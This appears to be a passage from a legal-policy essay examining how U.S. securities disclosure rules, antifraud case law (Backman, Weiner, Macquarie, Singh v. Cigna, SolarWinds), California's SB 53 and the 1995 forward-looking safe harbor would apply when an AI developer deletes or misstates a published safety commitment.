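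A company can also report an incident under Item 8.01, "Other Events", which is optional and has no deadline of its own. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) counted 41 companies that had disclosed cyber incidents on Form 8-K since April 2024, 26 under Item 8.01 and 15 under Item 1.05. SEC staff had encouraged the shift to Item 8.01, so it is not in itself evidence of evasion. Some companies had been using Item 1.05 for incidents they did not consider material or had not yet assessed, and in May 2024 Erik Gerding, the director of the SEC's corporation finance division, asked companies to report such incidents under a different item. Jenner & Block's *The SEC's Approach to Cybersecurity Disclosure Decisions* examines his statements.

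The counts therefore show how much depends on a company's own assessment of materiality, but they don't show that companies hid material incidents. According to a data vendor's guide, *Cybersecurity Incidents*, Upbound Group reported incidents under Item 8.01 in 2026, called them "not material" on current facts, and promised to reconsider if the facts changed. An outsider has little basis for checking such a judgment. Greenberg Traurig also found that recent reports gave more detail about affected systems and stolen data, particularly under Item 1.05, so that mandatory item seems more informative than Item 8.01.

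*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) says that the cyber rule, combined with strong enforcement, seems to have worked, and proposes a similar 8-K item for AI. Its dataset contains 7,856 Form 8-K filings that dealt with AI, from 1,741 companies, covering November 2022 to September 2025. Almost all concerned commercial matters, such as licensing agreements and financial results, so the option to report AI risks under Item 8.01 had evidently produced very little risk reporting. But the incidents that companies would report under the new item include systematic model failures, major outages and errors that require widespread customer remediation. The item would probably not cover a company's deletion of a safety promise, since that is not an incident of this kind.

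The cyber rule may not last. Banking groups petitioned the SEC in 2025 to rescind Item 1.05, and the SEC's *Comments on Joint Petition for Rulemaking* (2025) include submissions from a bank holding company, a manufacturers' association and consumer groups. Gharia's *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter* (2026) reports that on 10 April 2026 five financial trade associations asked the SEC to rescind Item 1.05 and the related annual disclosure, or else narrow both and add protection for forward-looking statements. In SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), the associations requested the same relief for foreign companies listed in the United States.

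They have a receptive audience in the SEC. According to a DLA Piper note on LexBlog, the commission now has a majority of Republican appointees, and Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, the two Republican commissioners in 2023, opposed the rule from the start. Companies were still filing under Item 1.05 in the summer of 2026. The vendor's guide cites River Financial Corp, which reported an incident on 25 June and then amended its report three times.

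### When an old statement becomes misleading

A company that abandons a policy not covered by the 8-K list may still have a duty to speak because of its earlier public statements about the policy. Judges developed two such duties under Rule 10b-5, the general antifraud rule. The duty to correct applies when a company discovers that a statement it made in good faith was untrue at the time. The duty to update applies when later events make a previously sound statement misleading. Courts broadly accept the duty to correct but disagree about the duty to update.

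The disagreement matters for safety promises, because most will have been sincere when the company made them. A developer that promised to pause and then changed its mind has nothing to correct. (It would have if it had said that its tests could detect a certain danger, and then found that they never could.)

In *Backman v. Polaroid* (1990), shareholders argued that Polaroid should have revised an earlier report once it became clear how badly its instant movie camera was selling. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, ruled for the company because the report had been accurate, but it left an exception for a statement with a "forward intent and connotation upon which parties may be expected to rely". An AI developer's promise to pause training fits that description fairly well.

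The Second Circuit, which covers New York, went further in *In re Time Warner* (1993). Time Warner had large debts from a merger and announced that it was seeking partners to invest in its businesses. When the search went poorly, it considered selling new shares, which would dilute existing shareholders. The court found the company's hopeful remarks about partners too indefinite to need updating. But it held that if a company announces a specific goal and how it intends to reach it, it may have to disclose an alternative that is under "active and serious consideration". On this reasoning, a developer that has told investors how it will keep its models safe might have to speak while its leaders are still debating whether to drop the pause.

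In *Stransky v. Cummins* (1995), a case about warranty costs on redesigned engines, the Seventh Circuit accepted the duty to correct but rejected the duty to update. The court reasoned that later events could not make a forecast fraudulent if it was reasonable given what the company knew at the time.

*In re Burlington Coat Factory* (1997) came close to that position for ordinary forecasts. An executive had said he was comfortable with analysts' earnings estimates, which turned out too high. The Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, held that such a remark implies only that the speaker made it reasonably and in good faith, not that the speaker will update it.

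Later that year, however, the same court let shareholders sue over a company's statement about its own policy in *Weiner v. Quaker Oats*. Quaker, a food company, had published a guideline that kept its debt in the upper 60s as a percentage of its total capital. It then bought the drinks company Snapple, which raised the figure to about 80%. The court held that investors could reasonably have expected Quaker to announce a change to the guideline. It dismissed the shareholders' claim about a vaguer projection of earnings growth.

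Of these cases, *Weiner* most resembles the deleted promise. Quaker's guideline was specific and concerned its own conduct, and Quaker chose to depart from it. But that specificity also exposed Quaker to the claim, so the duty to update gives companies another reason to be vague, at least in the courts that recognize it. Congress did not settle whether companies have this duty when it protected many forward-looking statements from lawsuits in 1995. It added only that the new protection itself created no duty to update.

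### Silence after *Macquarie*

The Supreme Court has not settled the split either, but in 2024 it narrowed the grounds for claims based on silence. Macquarie Infrastructure owned a company that stored fuel oil, including a high-sulfur type that an international shipping rule was about to make much less useful. Macquarie did not discuss the rule's effect in its filings. When it later announced a fall in storage contracts, its share price dropped about 41%. Moab Partners, an investor, argued that an SEC rule had required Macquarie to disclose the known trend, and that not doing so was fraud.

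In *Macquarie v. Moab*, the Supreme Court unanimously held that a "pure omission", where a company says nothing on a subject, does not violate Rule 10b-5(b), even if another rule required disclosure. Rule 10b-5(b) prohibits untrue statements and half-truths, which are statements made misleading by what they omit, so investors can still sue over those. The SEC can still enforce its own disclosure rules, and a separate provision lets investors sue when a registration statement for new shares leaves out something required. The Court did not decide whether other parts of Rule 10b-5 cover pure omissions.

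An investor therefore cannot sue under Rule 10b-5(b) merely because a company failed to report a waiver under Item 5.05. Only the SEC could be expected to pursue such a failure, and Langevoort's account suggests it has seldom tried.

What happens to the duty to update is less clear. A company can argue that a promise that was honest in 2026 cannot become a half-truth in 2027, because the rule requires judging statements "in the light of the circumstances under which they were made". Investors can reply that a company that leaves the promise on its website is still making a claim about the present, and so has not been silent. The reply seems stronger for a safety framework, which readers consult as a current document, than for an old press release, but a court could go either way.

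### A loss to investors and a loss to the public

All these antifraud claims also require materiality. Under *Basic v. Levinson*, courts weigh the probability of an uncertain event against its magnitude for the company. People who study AI risk reason in the same way, as Strauss and colleagues remark, but they consider harm to the public rather than to the company.

In an invented example, a developer is worth $100 billion and its model has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected loss to society is 0.1% of $1 trillion, or $1 billion. Shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth, because the law does not make them pay the company's debts. Their expected loss is at most 0.1% of $100 billion, which is $100 million, or 20 cents on a $200 share.

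If the harm were $10 trillion, the expected loss to society would rise to $10 billion, but the shareholders' expected loss would stay at $100 million because they can't lose more than their shares are worth. The gap is smaller for a more valuable company. Shareholders of a $1 trillion developer could have an expected loss of $1 billion, but that is still 0.1% of the company's value, or 20 cents on a $200 share.

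Deleting the promise to pause also has benefits for shareholders. Suppose there was a 20% chance that the company would have had to pause, at a cost of $5 billion. Removing the promise is then worth $1 billion to shareholders. If it also doubles the chance of the disaster to 0.2%, their expected loss from the disaster rises by $100 million, which leaves them $900 million better off. The expected harm to society from the $1 trillion disaster rises by $1 billion.

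On these numbers, a court could well find the deletion material because it is good news for investors. Those with a grievance would be the ones who sold their shares before they heard about it. The plaintiffs in *Basic* were in roughly this position, having sold while the company was denying merger talks that would have raised the price. People who might die in the disaster have no claim under Rule 10b-5 unless they also traded the shares.

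The investor standard can be broader than this, because a safety scandal that costs the company customers is far more likely than a catastrophe. *Basic* also sets no minimum percentage, and SEC staff warned companies in 1999 against treating everything below 5% as immaterial. Strauss and colleagues prefer to measure effects on a company's operations, customers and finances because courts and investors already understand such effects. Their argument works for outages and faulty products, where the company bears much of the damage, but works badly for catastrophic risk because almost all the damage falls on others.

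### The deleted promise under each rule

Suppose the developer that deletes its promise on Monday 1 March 2027 is a listed company. The table lists what would require it to disclose the deletion.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Who judges importance | Reasons owed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 5.05, code of ethics | Substantive amendment, waiver or implicit waiver | Four business days | The company | No |
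| Item 1.05, cyber incidents | The company's finding that an incident is material | Four business days after the finding | The company | No |
| Item 8.01, other events | The company's own choice | None | The company | No |
| Duty to correct | Discovery that a statement was untrue when made | Promptly, with no fixed number of days | The company, then a court | No |
| Duty to update, where courts accept it | Events that make a sound statement misleading | Promptly, with no fixed number of days | The company, then a court | No |
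| Rule 10b-5(b) after *Macquarie* | An untrue statement or a half-truth | When the company speaks | The company, then a court | No |
| SB 53 | Material modification of the framework | 30 days | The developer, then the Attorney General or a court | Yes |

Item 5.05 does not apply because the promise is in a safety framework, which is separate from the company's code of ethics. If the promise were in the code, the company would have until Friday 5 March to report the change. Item 1.05 does not apply either, since nobody has attacked the company's systems. Item 8.01 lets management decide whether to report the change.

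A pause promise would be harder to remove quietly from the company's articles of incorporation, or from a binding contract with a major customer, than from a safety framework, because Form 8-K would require more disclosure. Under Item 5.03, a company that amends its articles or bylaws, even immaterially, must describe the new provision and, where applicable, the previous one, unless it has already told shareholders about the proposal. Under Item 1.02, a company that ends a material contract early must describe the material circumstances, which comes close to giving reasons.

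The duty to correct does not help investors if the promise was sincere. The duty to update might, depending on the court. In the Seventh Circuit, the company could stay silent about its change of mind. In the Third Circuit, investors could cite *Weiner* if the promise was specific enough. In the Second Circuit, they might argue that the duty arose in February, when leadership was seriously considering the change. In any court, they would have to show that the deletion mattered to investors and overcome the argument that *Macquarie* protects silence.

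The company takes a greater risk if it keeps talking about safety. Suppose an executive tells investors on 10 March that "our framework governs every training run". The statement is true, but it could mislead anyone who remembers the promise and doesn't know the company has dropped it.

Regardless, SB 53 requires the company to disclose the change and publish a justification by 31 March, and that justification is a public statement. If the company blames a faulty test when its leaders were really worried about a competitor's launch, it has made an untrue statement of the kind that Rule 10b-5(b) covers. The Attorney General could also seek a penalty under SB 53. But an investor who sued would have to prove that the deception caused a financial loss, which would be difficult for anyone who kept the shares while the deletion pushed up the price.

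## Court cases on broken public commitments

Judge José Cabranes wrote in *Singh v. Cigna Corp* (2019) that an investor seeking damages under Rule 10b-5 must prove a material misrepresentation or omission, a wrongful state of mind (scienter), a connection with the purchase or sale of a security, reliance on the misrepresentation, a financial loss, and a causal link between the misrepresentation and the loss.

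Securities fraud requires intent or recklessness, so an honest mistake does not qualify. Under a 1995 statute, investors must set out facts that strongly suggest the company acted with intent or recklessness. The Supreme Court held in *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007) that this explanation must be at least as compelling as any innocent one. Investors usually have to meet this standard without the company's internal documents, because the same statute halts the exchange of evidence until the judge rules on the company's motion to dismiss.

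Reliance is easier to show. Under *Basic v. Levinson*, courts may presume that anyone who buys a widely traded share relies on its price, and that the price reflects the company's public statements, so a shareholder need not have read the code of ethics or safety policy at issue. Suits over such policies more often fail because a judge finds the company's words to be puffery, meaning too vague for any reasonable investor to rely on.

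### Codes of ethics and compliance statements

In 2006 Hewlett-Packard admitted that its investigators had obtained the phone records of directors and journalists by impersonating them. The company revised its code of conduct, and its chief executive, Mark Hurd, publicly promoted high ethical standards. Hurd resigned in 2010 after an internal inquiry found that he had broken the code, partly through inaccurate expense reports connected with a contractor. The share price fell, and a pension fund sued.

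The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes California, ruled for the company in *Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard* (2017). It held that a code of ethics is "inherently aspirational" because it expresses a view about how people should behave and doesn't imply that they always do. The court feared that reading a code as a claim of compliance would turn almost any wrongdoing by an executive into securities fraud.

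The court also reasoned that SEC rules call for companies to publish such codes, so the publication would hardly have influenced an investor. A listed AI developer could likewise argue that it published its safety framework only because SB 53 required it to. But SB 53, unlike the SEC's rule on codes, also requires a company to have the document and comply with it, so a reader has better grounds for treating the framework as an account of what the developer does.

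*Singh v. Cigna* applied the puffery doctrine to statements about legal compliance. Cigna, a health insurer, had bought a company that sold plans under Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people. In its 2013 annual report, Cigna claimed to have "established policies and procedures to comply with applicable requirements", and senior executives praised integrity in a pamphlet on ethics. Between April 2014 and December 2015, the Medicare agency sent Cigna more than 75 notices of non-compliance. The agency suspended enrollment in Cigna's plans in January 2016, and Cigna's shares fell about 3% over four days.

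The Second Circuit called Cigna's ethics pamphlet a "textbook example" of puffery. It also found the statements in the annual reports generic, and noted that Cigna had surrounded them with warnings about how complex the rules were. The law firm Dorsey (2019) read the decision as guidance to companies on how to describe their compliance policies.

Cigna also removed the sentence about established policies and procedures from its next annual report, by which time the notices had begun to arrive. The court thought unsettled health regulation probably explained the change and drew no conclusion against Cigna. A large AI developer that removed a comparable sentence from its framework would have to publish a justification if the change counted as a material modification.

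### Claims that survived

Cabranes contrasted Cigna's wording with the share prospectus of a Chinese solar panel maker, the subject of *Meyer v. Jinkosolar* (2014). Jinkosolar's prospectus described pollution equipment at its plants, environmental teams on duty 24 hours a day, and a record without fines. Investors alleged that these measures were already failing to prevent toxic discharges when the company sold the shares. The Second Circuit let the suit proceed, although the prospectus also warned that regulators could fine or close a plant.

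A code of conduct can also support a claim. Signet Jewelers told investors that it based employment decisions solely on merit and gave staff confidential ways to report misconduct. In a private arbitration, many employees had sworn that managers harassed women, demanded sexual favors and punished those who complained. In November 2018 Judge Colleen McMahon, of the federal trial court in Manhattan, refused to dismiss the investors' suit, because the statements were directly at odds with the alleged conduct.

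Signet tried again after *Singh*, and McMahon replied that the decision "did not purport to change the well-established law regarding materiality". Pomerantz's *Statements About Corporate Legal and Regulatory Compliance Can Constitute Securities Fraud* cites her ruling as evidence that *Singh* is a much smaller victory for companies than their lawyers suggest. Pomerantz represents investors, so it has an interest in that reading. Signet settled in 2020 for $240 million, which also covered claims about its lending business.

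A mining case is closer to AI safety. In April 2010, an explosion at a Massey Energy coal mine killed 29 people. Investors alleged that the company had claimed to put safety first and published an understated injury rate while federal inspectors repeatedly cited it for serious violations. In 2012, a court in West Virginia let their suit proceed.

A technical term, like a number, can make a public statement specific enough for a court to test. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) describes a suit against General Motors and Cruise, its self-driving car company, whose executives had called the cars "fully driverless" and capable of "Level 4 autonomy". In March 2025 a federal judge in Michigan rejected the claim over "fully driverless" because investors would have understood it to mean only that no safety driver sat in the car. The claim over "Level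 4" survived because an engineering standard defines the term, so the court could measure the cars against it.

In the successful complaints, the company had described its present practice or record concretely enough to be checked, and already had facts that contradicted the description. The contradiction was the main reason the complaint in *Signet* succeeded, since the company's code was not much more detailed than many that courts have dismissed. The table applies this reasoning to four sentences that a hypothetical AI developer might publish.

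| Sentence | What would contradict it | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| "Safety comes before everything else here." | Nothing definite | Puffery |
| "We have processes for managing catastrophic risk." | Having no processes at all | Probably puffery, as in *Singh* |
| "We test every model for help with biological weapons before release." | A record of an untested release | A factual claim, and fraud if the company knew it was false |
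| "We will pause training if a model crosses this threshold." | A decision, already taken, not to pause | Depends partly on the special rules for forward-looking statements |

### Opinions and share prices

A company may try to protect itself by presenting a claim as a belief. Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, said in a registration statement that it believed its contracts with drug makers were lawful. The government later accused it of taking kickbacks. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong.

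But the Court also held that an opinion can mislead through what the speaker leaves out. When a company states a belief about the law, investors expect it to have a reasonable basis, such as advice from a lawyer. A company that never asked a lawyer, or that knew the government disagreed, may have to say so. It need not mention every doubt. In the Court's example, it can stay silent about one junior lawyer's reservations if six senior colleagues approved the conduct.

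*Omnicare* concerned a provision on registration statements that does not require proof of intent, but courts have since applied its reasoning to Rule 10b-5. Saying "we believe our safeguards are adequate" would therefore give an AI developer limited protection if its own testers had just defeated those safeguards, or if nobody had tested them.

The Goldman Sachs litigation concerned whether generic statements affected the share price. Goldman had told investors that "our clients' interests always come first" and that it had extensive procedures for conflicts of interest. In April 2010 the SEC accused the bank of selling clients a mortgage investment without telling them that a hedge fund betting against the mortgages had helped to choose them. Goldman's shares fell about 13% that day.

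Goldman's shareholders argued that the bank's statements had kept its share price from falling, not that they had raised it, because the price would have dropped earlier if the bank had admitted its conflicts. In 2021 the Supreme Court did not rule on whether this theory is valid, but it told courts to consider how generic a statement is when deciding whether it affected the price. If the original statement is generic and the later bad news is specific, it is harder to infer that the news lowered the price by correcting the statement. In 2023 the Second Circuit found too great a mismatch between Goldman's statements and the later news and ordered the trial court to decertify the class, about 13 years after the litigation began. Decertification usually ends such a case, because few shareholders have lost enough to justify the cost of suing on their own.

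### The Security Statement of SolarWinds

The case most similar to a dispute over a published safety policy involves SolarWinds, a Texas company whose Orion software monitors computer networks for businesses and government agencies. From 2017 the company kept a "Security Statement" for customers on its website. In it, SolarWinds claimed to follow a cybersecurity framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, build its software under a secure development process, and monitor its own network. It also claimed to enforce complex passwords and give employees access only to the systems they needed for their work.

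In December 2020 SolarWinds disclosed that hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to its Orion software. As many as 18,000 customers had installed the updates. The US government attributed the operation to Russian intelligence. In October 2023 the SEC sued the company and its head of security, Timothy Brown, for fraud.

According to the SEC's complaint, the company's internal records described much weaker security than its website did. In 2018 an engineer warned that the remote access arrangements were "not very secure" and that an intruder could do almost anything without being noticed until it was too late. Brown wrote in a presentation that the state of security left critical assets "very vulnerable". Many employees had administrator rights they did not need. A password for a server that distributed software was "solarwinds123", and it had appeared publicly online. A preliminary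 internal review in 2019 compared the company's practices with 325 controls from a federal standard and found about 6% of them in place.

In July 2024, Judge Paul Engelmayer, also of the Manhattan court, ruled on the motion to dismiss and let the fraud claims over the Security Statement proceed against both defendants. The passages on access controls and passwords were specific. The SEC alleged that the company's practice was plainly different and that Brown knew about the problems. The judge did not need to decide whether the other three assertions in the statement were also misleading. SolarWinds argued that it had written the page for customers, but investors could read it too, and good security mattered a great deal to a company that sold software for its customers' networks.

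The judge dismissed most of the SEC's other claims. He ruled that press releases, blog posts and podcasts about SolarWinds's commitment to high security standards were puffery. He found the company's risk factors adequate, and he thought the SEC was relying on hindsight when it attacked the first reports of the hack. He also rejected the SEC's argument that weak cybersecurity violated a law on internal accounting controls, because he read that law as covering only financial accounting. The comparison between the Security Statement and the blog posts is unusually good evidence on the effect of wording, since the company, the security failures and the judge were the same.

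No court decided whether the Security Statement was false. A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes the allegations are true, and SolarWinds disputed them. On 2 July 2025, before any ruling on summary judgment, the parties announced a settlement in principle, but they never finalized it, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SolarWinds Dismissed* (2025). On 20 November 2025 the SEC dropped the case and gave up the right to bring it again over the same conduct. The company and Brown paid nothing but waived any claim against the government over the litigation.

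The SEC's *Joint Stipulation to Dismiss, and Releases* (2025) gives no reason for the dismissal beyond the 2024 ruling and the agency's discretion. In its public notice, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), the SEC added that the decision "does not necessarily reflect the Commission's position on any other case". The 2024 ruling therefore still stands as a reading of the law, though it does not bind other judges. Shareholders had also sued over the Security Statement, with more success than the SEC. Their suit survived a motion to dismiss in 2022, and the company settled it for $26 million.

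The SolarWinds case is an imperfect analogy for AI frameworks in two main ways. The claims that survived concerned present practice, while much of a framework describes what a developer will do when a model reaches a certain capability level. SolarWinds could also have avoided the risk by taking the page down, whereas a large frontier developer has to keep its framework published.

### The ban on misleading statements in SB 53

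SB 53 prohibits a frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer also may not make such a statement about its implementation of, or compliance with, its framework. The ban covers executives' statements in interviews, blog posts and testimony, as well as statements in the framework itself.

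Mayer Brown (2025) describes the general ban as applying to every frontier developer, but the civil penalties apply to large ones, as PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* notes. A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue can therefore violate the ban without facing those penalties.

The ban does not apply to a developer's statement if it was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose a chief executive tells a reporter that none of her company's models can help a novice build a biological weapon, and she is wrong. If she relied on competent tests, the exception protects her company. If she sincerely believed the claim but nobody had run the tests, she spoke in good faith but probably not reasonably, so the company could be liable. If she had read an internal report that contradicted the claim, she did not speak in good faith.

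An investor suing under Rule 10b-5 would have the most difficulty against an executive who sincerely believed her safety claim but had no tests to support it. Carelessness alone is not fraud, though a court might call it reckless to state the claim as fact with no evidence. SB 53 covers her more easily. It also reduces the reward for avoiding tests that might produce unwelcome results, since a developer without results has little basis for reassuring anyone. A developer can still stay silent on any point that neither the framework nor the required reports must cover.

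Late amendments to SB 53 added the good-faith exception and, according to a California Assembly bill analysis, also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The law does not state who must prove good faith. California courts usually place that burden on the party that claims an exception, which here would be the developer.

| | Investor under Rule 10b-5 | SEC | California's Attorney General under SB 53 |
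|---|---|---|---|
| Whose view of importance counts | A reasonable investor's | A reasonable investor's | Undefined |
| State of mind | Intent or recklessness | The same under Rule 10b-5; carelessness is enough for some other fraud claims | No intent required, but honest and reasonable statements are exempt |
| Reliance and financial loss | Must prove both | Need not prove either | Need not prove either |
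| Internal documents before suing | Usually none | Can subpoena them | Can subpoena them under general state law |
| Money at stake | Investors' losses, with no fixed limit | Penalties and repayment of profits | Up to $1 million per violation |

Investor losses from a false safety claim can far exceed the penalties under SB 53. Suppose a developer with 500 million shares at $200 falsely claims to have tested all its models, and the lie keeps the share price $6 too high. If investors bought 200 million of those shares at the inflated price and still held them when the truth came out, they would lose about $1.2 billion. The Attorney General would need to prove 1,200 violations at the maximum penalty of $1 million each to match that amount, and SB 53 does not specify whether an uncorrected web page counts as one violation or as a new one every day.

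But the investors have a case only if the share price falls. If an employee exposes the lie before anyone is hurt, and customers don't care, the price may hardly move, though the Attorney General could still seek a penalty. Private suits therefore threaten developers most when a lie hid something costly to shareholders, and a public enforcer is more useful when the danger was mainly to other people.

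A public enforcer can also decline to act. The SEC dropped its case against SolarWinds after a judge had let its main claim proceed, and California's Attorney General could likewise drop a case against an AI developer or never bring one. Investors can sue listed companies themselves, but members of the public cannot sue for penalties under SB 53.

Someone must also discover the falsehood. The SolarWinds records came to light through investigations after a huge hack. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence sooner. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counts it as a major success that employees can tell the authorities about misleading statements about a framework or failures to comply with it. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for certain employees and, according to PolicyRisk, brief officers and directors on it every quarter.

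Those briefings could help investors too. Pao and colleagues argue that a similar requirement in Connecticut would let plaintiffs allege that a company knew its public account of AI risk was false. They point to Cruise, which publicly suggested that its car had stopped when it hit a pedestrian, although the car had dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise had to tell regulators what happened, and the court compared the regulatory record with the company's public statements when it let the claims proceed. Investors might use an AI developer's confidential incident reports in the same way if they obtained them in litigation.

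### Whether courts reward vagueness

Pao and colleagues, partners at the law firm Cooley, observe that courts often treat general statements about safety or responsible governance as puffery. Based on the cases, they advise companies to prefer "plain, nontechnical language" in public statements and to check for words such as "all" and "every". The economic model of specific and vague promises predicts the same response when people can punish only broken specific promises.

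The courts that ruled for Hewlett-Packard, Cigna and Goldman thought vague statements had little influence on investors, so a company that avoids liability by being vague also gives up most of the benefit of being believed. The complaints in *Jinkosolar* and *SolarWinds* survived because the companies had allegedly made false statements that were detailed enough to be disproved. A company faces much less legal risk if it describes its present practice in detail and keeps the description accurate. A detailed promise is harder to protect this way because later events can prevent the company from keeping it.

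Reported cases also give a distorted picture of the risk of being sued over a precise policy. They begin when something goes wrong, so they leave out companies that published precise, accurate policies and were never sued. Measuring the risk would require comparing how often companies with precise policies and companies with vague ones are sued. Court decisions do not provide those figures, and they reveal little about how companies changed their wording afterward.

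SB 53 gives developers less freedom to be vague than securities law does. A developer's framework must cover ten set topics, and failing to publish or follow it is a violation even if the developer said nothing misleading and no investor lost money. Hewlett-Packard could defend itself against the pension fund by calling its code of conduct aspirational, but a developer that ignored a concrete procedure in its framework could not easily use that defense against the Attorney General.

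Commenters on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* debated whether a penalty for false statements would give developers another reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. One participant replied that the penalty does more good than harm if developers must discuss the risk in enough detail anyway, which SB 53 probably requires, depending on how the state implements it.

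Frameworks published under SB 53 may contain little detail, because a developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each topic. The developer may also redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as it explains the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keeps the full text for five years. Each developer also defines its own danger thresholds and can later redefine them, whereas Cruise could not change the meaning of "Level 4".

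Another objection is that a company can comply with a ban on misleading statements by accurately describing weak safeguards. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues for requiring reasonable safeguards and forbidding the release of models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks, as New York's bill did before it was amended. Courts could then judge a company against a standard other than its own statements. But judges or regulators would have to decide what counts as a reasonable safeguard against a catastrophe that has never happened, and experts still disagree about this.

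## Cases, studies and experiments on the forward-looking safe harbor

A promise to pause training is a statement about the future. Since 1995, a federal safe harbor has protected listed companies from liability in many private lawsuits over such statements, even when the statements turn out to be wrong, if the companies meet set conditions. The cases show how well those conditions separate honest plans that failed from misleading ones. A safe harbor for AI safety frameworks would have to make the same distinction.

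### Why Congress passed it and how it works

Congress created the safe harbor in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. Managers had been keeping forecasts to themselves for fear that investors would sue if the forecasts proved wrong. *In re Harman International Industries, Inc. Securities Litigation* (Judge Rogers, 2015) recounts that a congressional report called this the "muzzling effect" of liability.

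An older SEC rule already protected forecasts that had a reasonable basis, but only in certain filings with the agency. Some legislators wanted to extend that rule to press releases and spoken remarks, and others wanted no new protection. According to Judge Easterbrook's opinion in *Asher v. Baxter International Incorporated* (2004), they compromised by protecting forecasts that came with "meaningful cautionary statements". He complained that this phrase "is not itself meaningful", because it rules out a bare "buyer beware" but doesn't specify what a company must write instead.

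The statutory safe harbor covers financial projections and also "the plans and objectives of management for future operations", including plans for products and services. A listed developer's promise to pause training would therefore probably qualify. The company must already be subject to the SEC's reporting requirements when it makes the statement. The safe harbor also protects an outside reviewer whom the company hires to make a statement on its behalf, which might include a firm that assesses a developer's safety plans.

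A company can reach the safe harbor by three routes, and it needs only one of them.

Under the caution route, the company must identify the statement as forward-looking and accompany it with warnings about important factors that could make the outcome differ materially. An executive on a call with analysts can give a short warning and direct listeners to a written document for the rest.

The immateriality route protects a statement that would not matter to a reasonable investor. It adds little protection because investors suing under Rule 10b-5 must prove materiality anyway.

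The knowledge route protects the company unless investors prove that an executive officer made or approved the statement with actual knowledge that it was false or misleading. Recklessness is enough for an ordinary claim under Rule 10b-5, but not here. For example, an executive might announce that a security upgrade will be finished by December, relying on an estimate from last year that she never checked. A court might call that reckless, but the company is protected if she believed the date.

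### What the safe harbor leaves out

The safe harbor applies only to private lawsuits. The SEC can still sue over a misleading forecast, and so can a state attorney general under state law. The safe harbor is also limited to forward-looking statements, such as "we will test every model before release," and does not cover statements of present or past fact, such as "we test every model before release."

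Congress also excluded from the safe harbor forward-looking statements made in connection with an initial public offering or a tender offer (a public bid to buy a company's shares from its shareholders), and those in financial statements that follow standard accounting principles. If Anthropic or SpaceX announced a safety goal with a deadline in connection with its initial public offering, the safe harbor would not apply, though it could cover the same goal in a later annual report. For some of the excluded statements, companies can still rely on an older doctrine called "bespeaks caution", under which judges can find that clear warnings kept a forecast from being misleading.

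For three years after a court or agency orders a company not to violate the antifraud provisions of the securities laws again, the company has no safe harbor for forward-looking statements about its business. An SEC settlement that includes such an order can therefore expose the company to private suits over its later forecasts.

The SEC can change the exclusions by rule, but most of what it and its chairman, Paul Atkins, proposed in 2026 concerned other protections. Corso (2026) reports in *SEC's Atkins Floats Litigation 'Safe Harbor' For Public Cos* that Atkins suggested in February protecting companies from shareholder suits for failing to report how highly publicized events affected them. Such a protection would cover omissions, whereas the 1995 act encourages companies to make forward-looking statements.

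On 19 May the SEC proposed broader safe harbors under its Rules 163A, 168 and 169, according to Croke Fairchild's *SEC Proposed Reforms to Registered Offerings and Filer Status Framework* (2026). These rules let a company continue its ordinary communications around the time of an offering without being accused of promoting the shares too early (gun-jumping). They share a name with the 1995 provision but serve a different purpose. Another proposal in the package would open a short registration form to many more companies, and Dunshee (2026) gives 27 July as the deadline for comments on it. A third would let large newly listed companies avoid some of the more demanding disclosure rules for up to five years, and Bloomberg Tax's *SEC Floats Reducing Issuer Disclosures in Push for More IPOs* (2026) named SpaceX as a possible beneficiary. None of these proposals, as described, would change the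 caution route or the knowledge route. The official text of the statute as of August 2025 lists no amendment since 1995.

### Warnings that do not change with the risks

Baxter, a maker of medical products, told investors in November 2001 to expect revenue growth in the "low teens" for 2002. It often called its forecasts "our 2002 full-year commitments". In July 2002 it released results that fell short of analysts' expectations, and its shares dropped from $43 to $32.

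Baxter had published a long list of risks, including interest rates, competition, manufacturing capacity and legal developments affecting three named products. The trial judge thought the list was enough for the safe harbor and dismissed the investors' suit. The Seventh Circuit reinstated it in *Asher*. Judge Easterbrook agreed that the list was not boilerplate, because it contained facts about Baxter. But he reasoned that a company could avoid liability too easily if it only had to name its lines of business and say that any of them might have problems.

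The court was troubled that Baxter kept repeating the same forecasts and warnings as its circumstances changed. According to the complaint, Baxter had closed the plants that made its cheapest dialysis products, and in March 2002 a sterility failure destroyed batches of a major product at a cost of more than $10 million. The court inferred only that Baxter might have left out the most important risks. Investors could not find out without internal documents, so the case had to continue, and Baxter could still win if the documents showed that it had listed the main risks. The court issued another opinion in the same litigation more than three years later (Easterbrook 2007). A company that fails to qualify for the safe harbor at the outset can thus face years of expense even if it did nothing wrong.

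*Asher* also limits what a warning must contain. A company need not predict the event that actually makes its forecast wrong, attach probabilities to each risk, or publish the calculations behind the forecast. Easterbrook reasoned that rivals would gain more than investors from details such as how Baxter had restored production after the sterility failure. A developer could similarly argue that details about the weak points in its security would help thieves more than the disclosure's intended readers.

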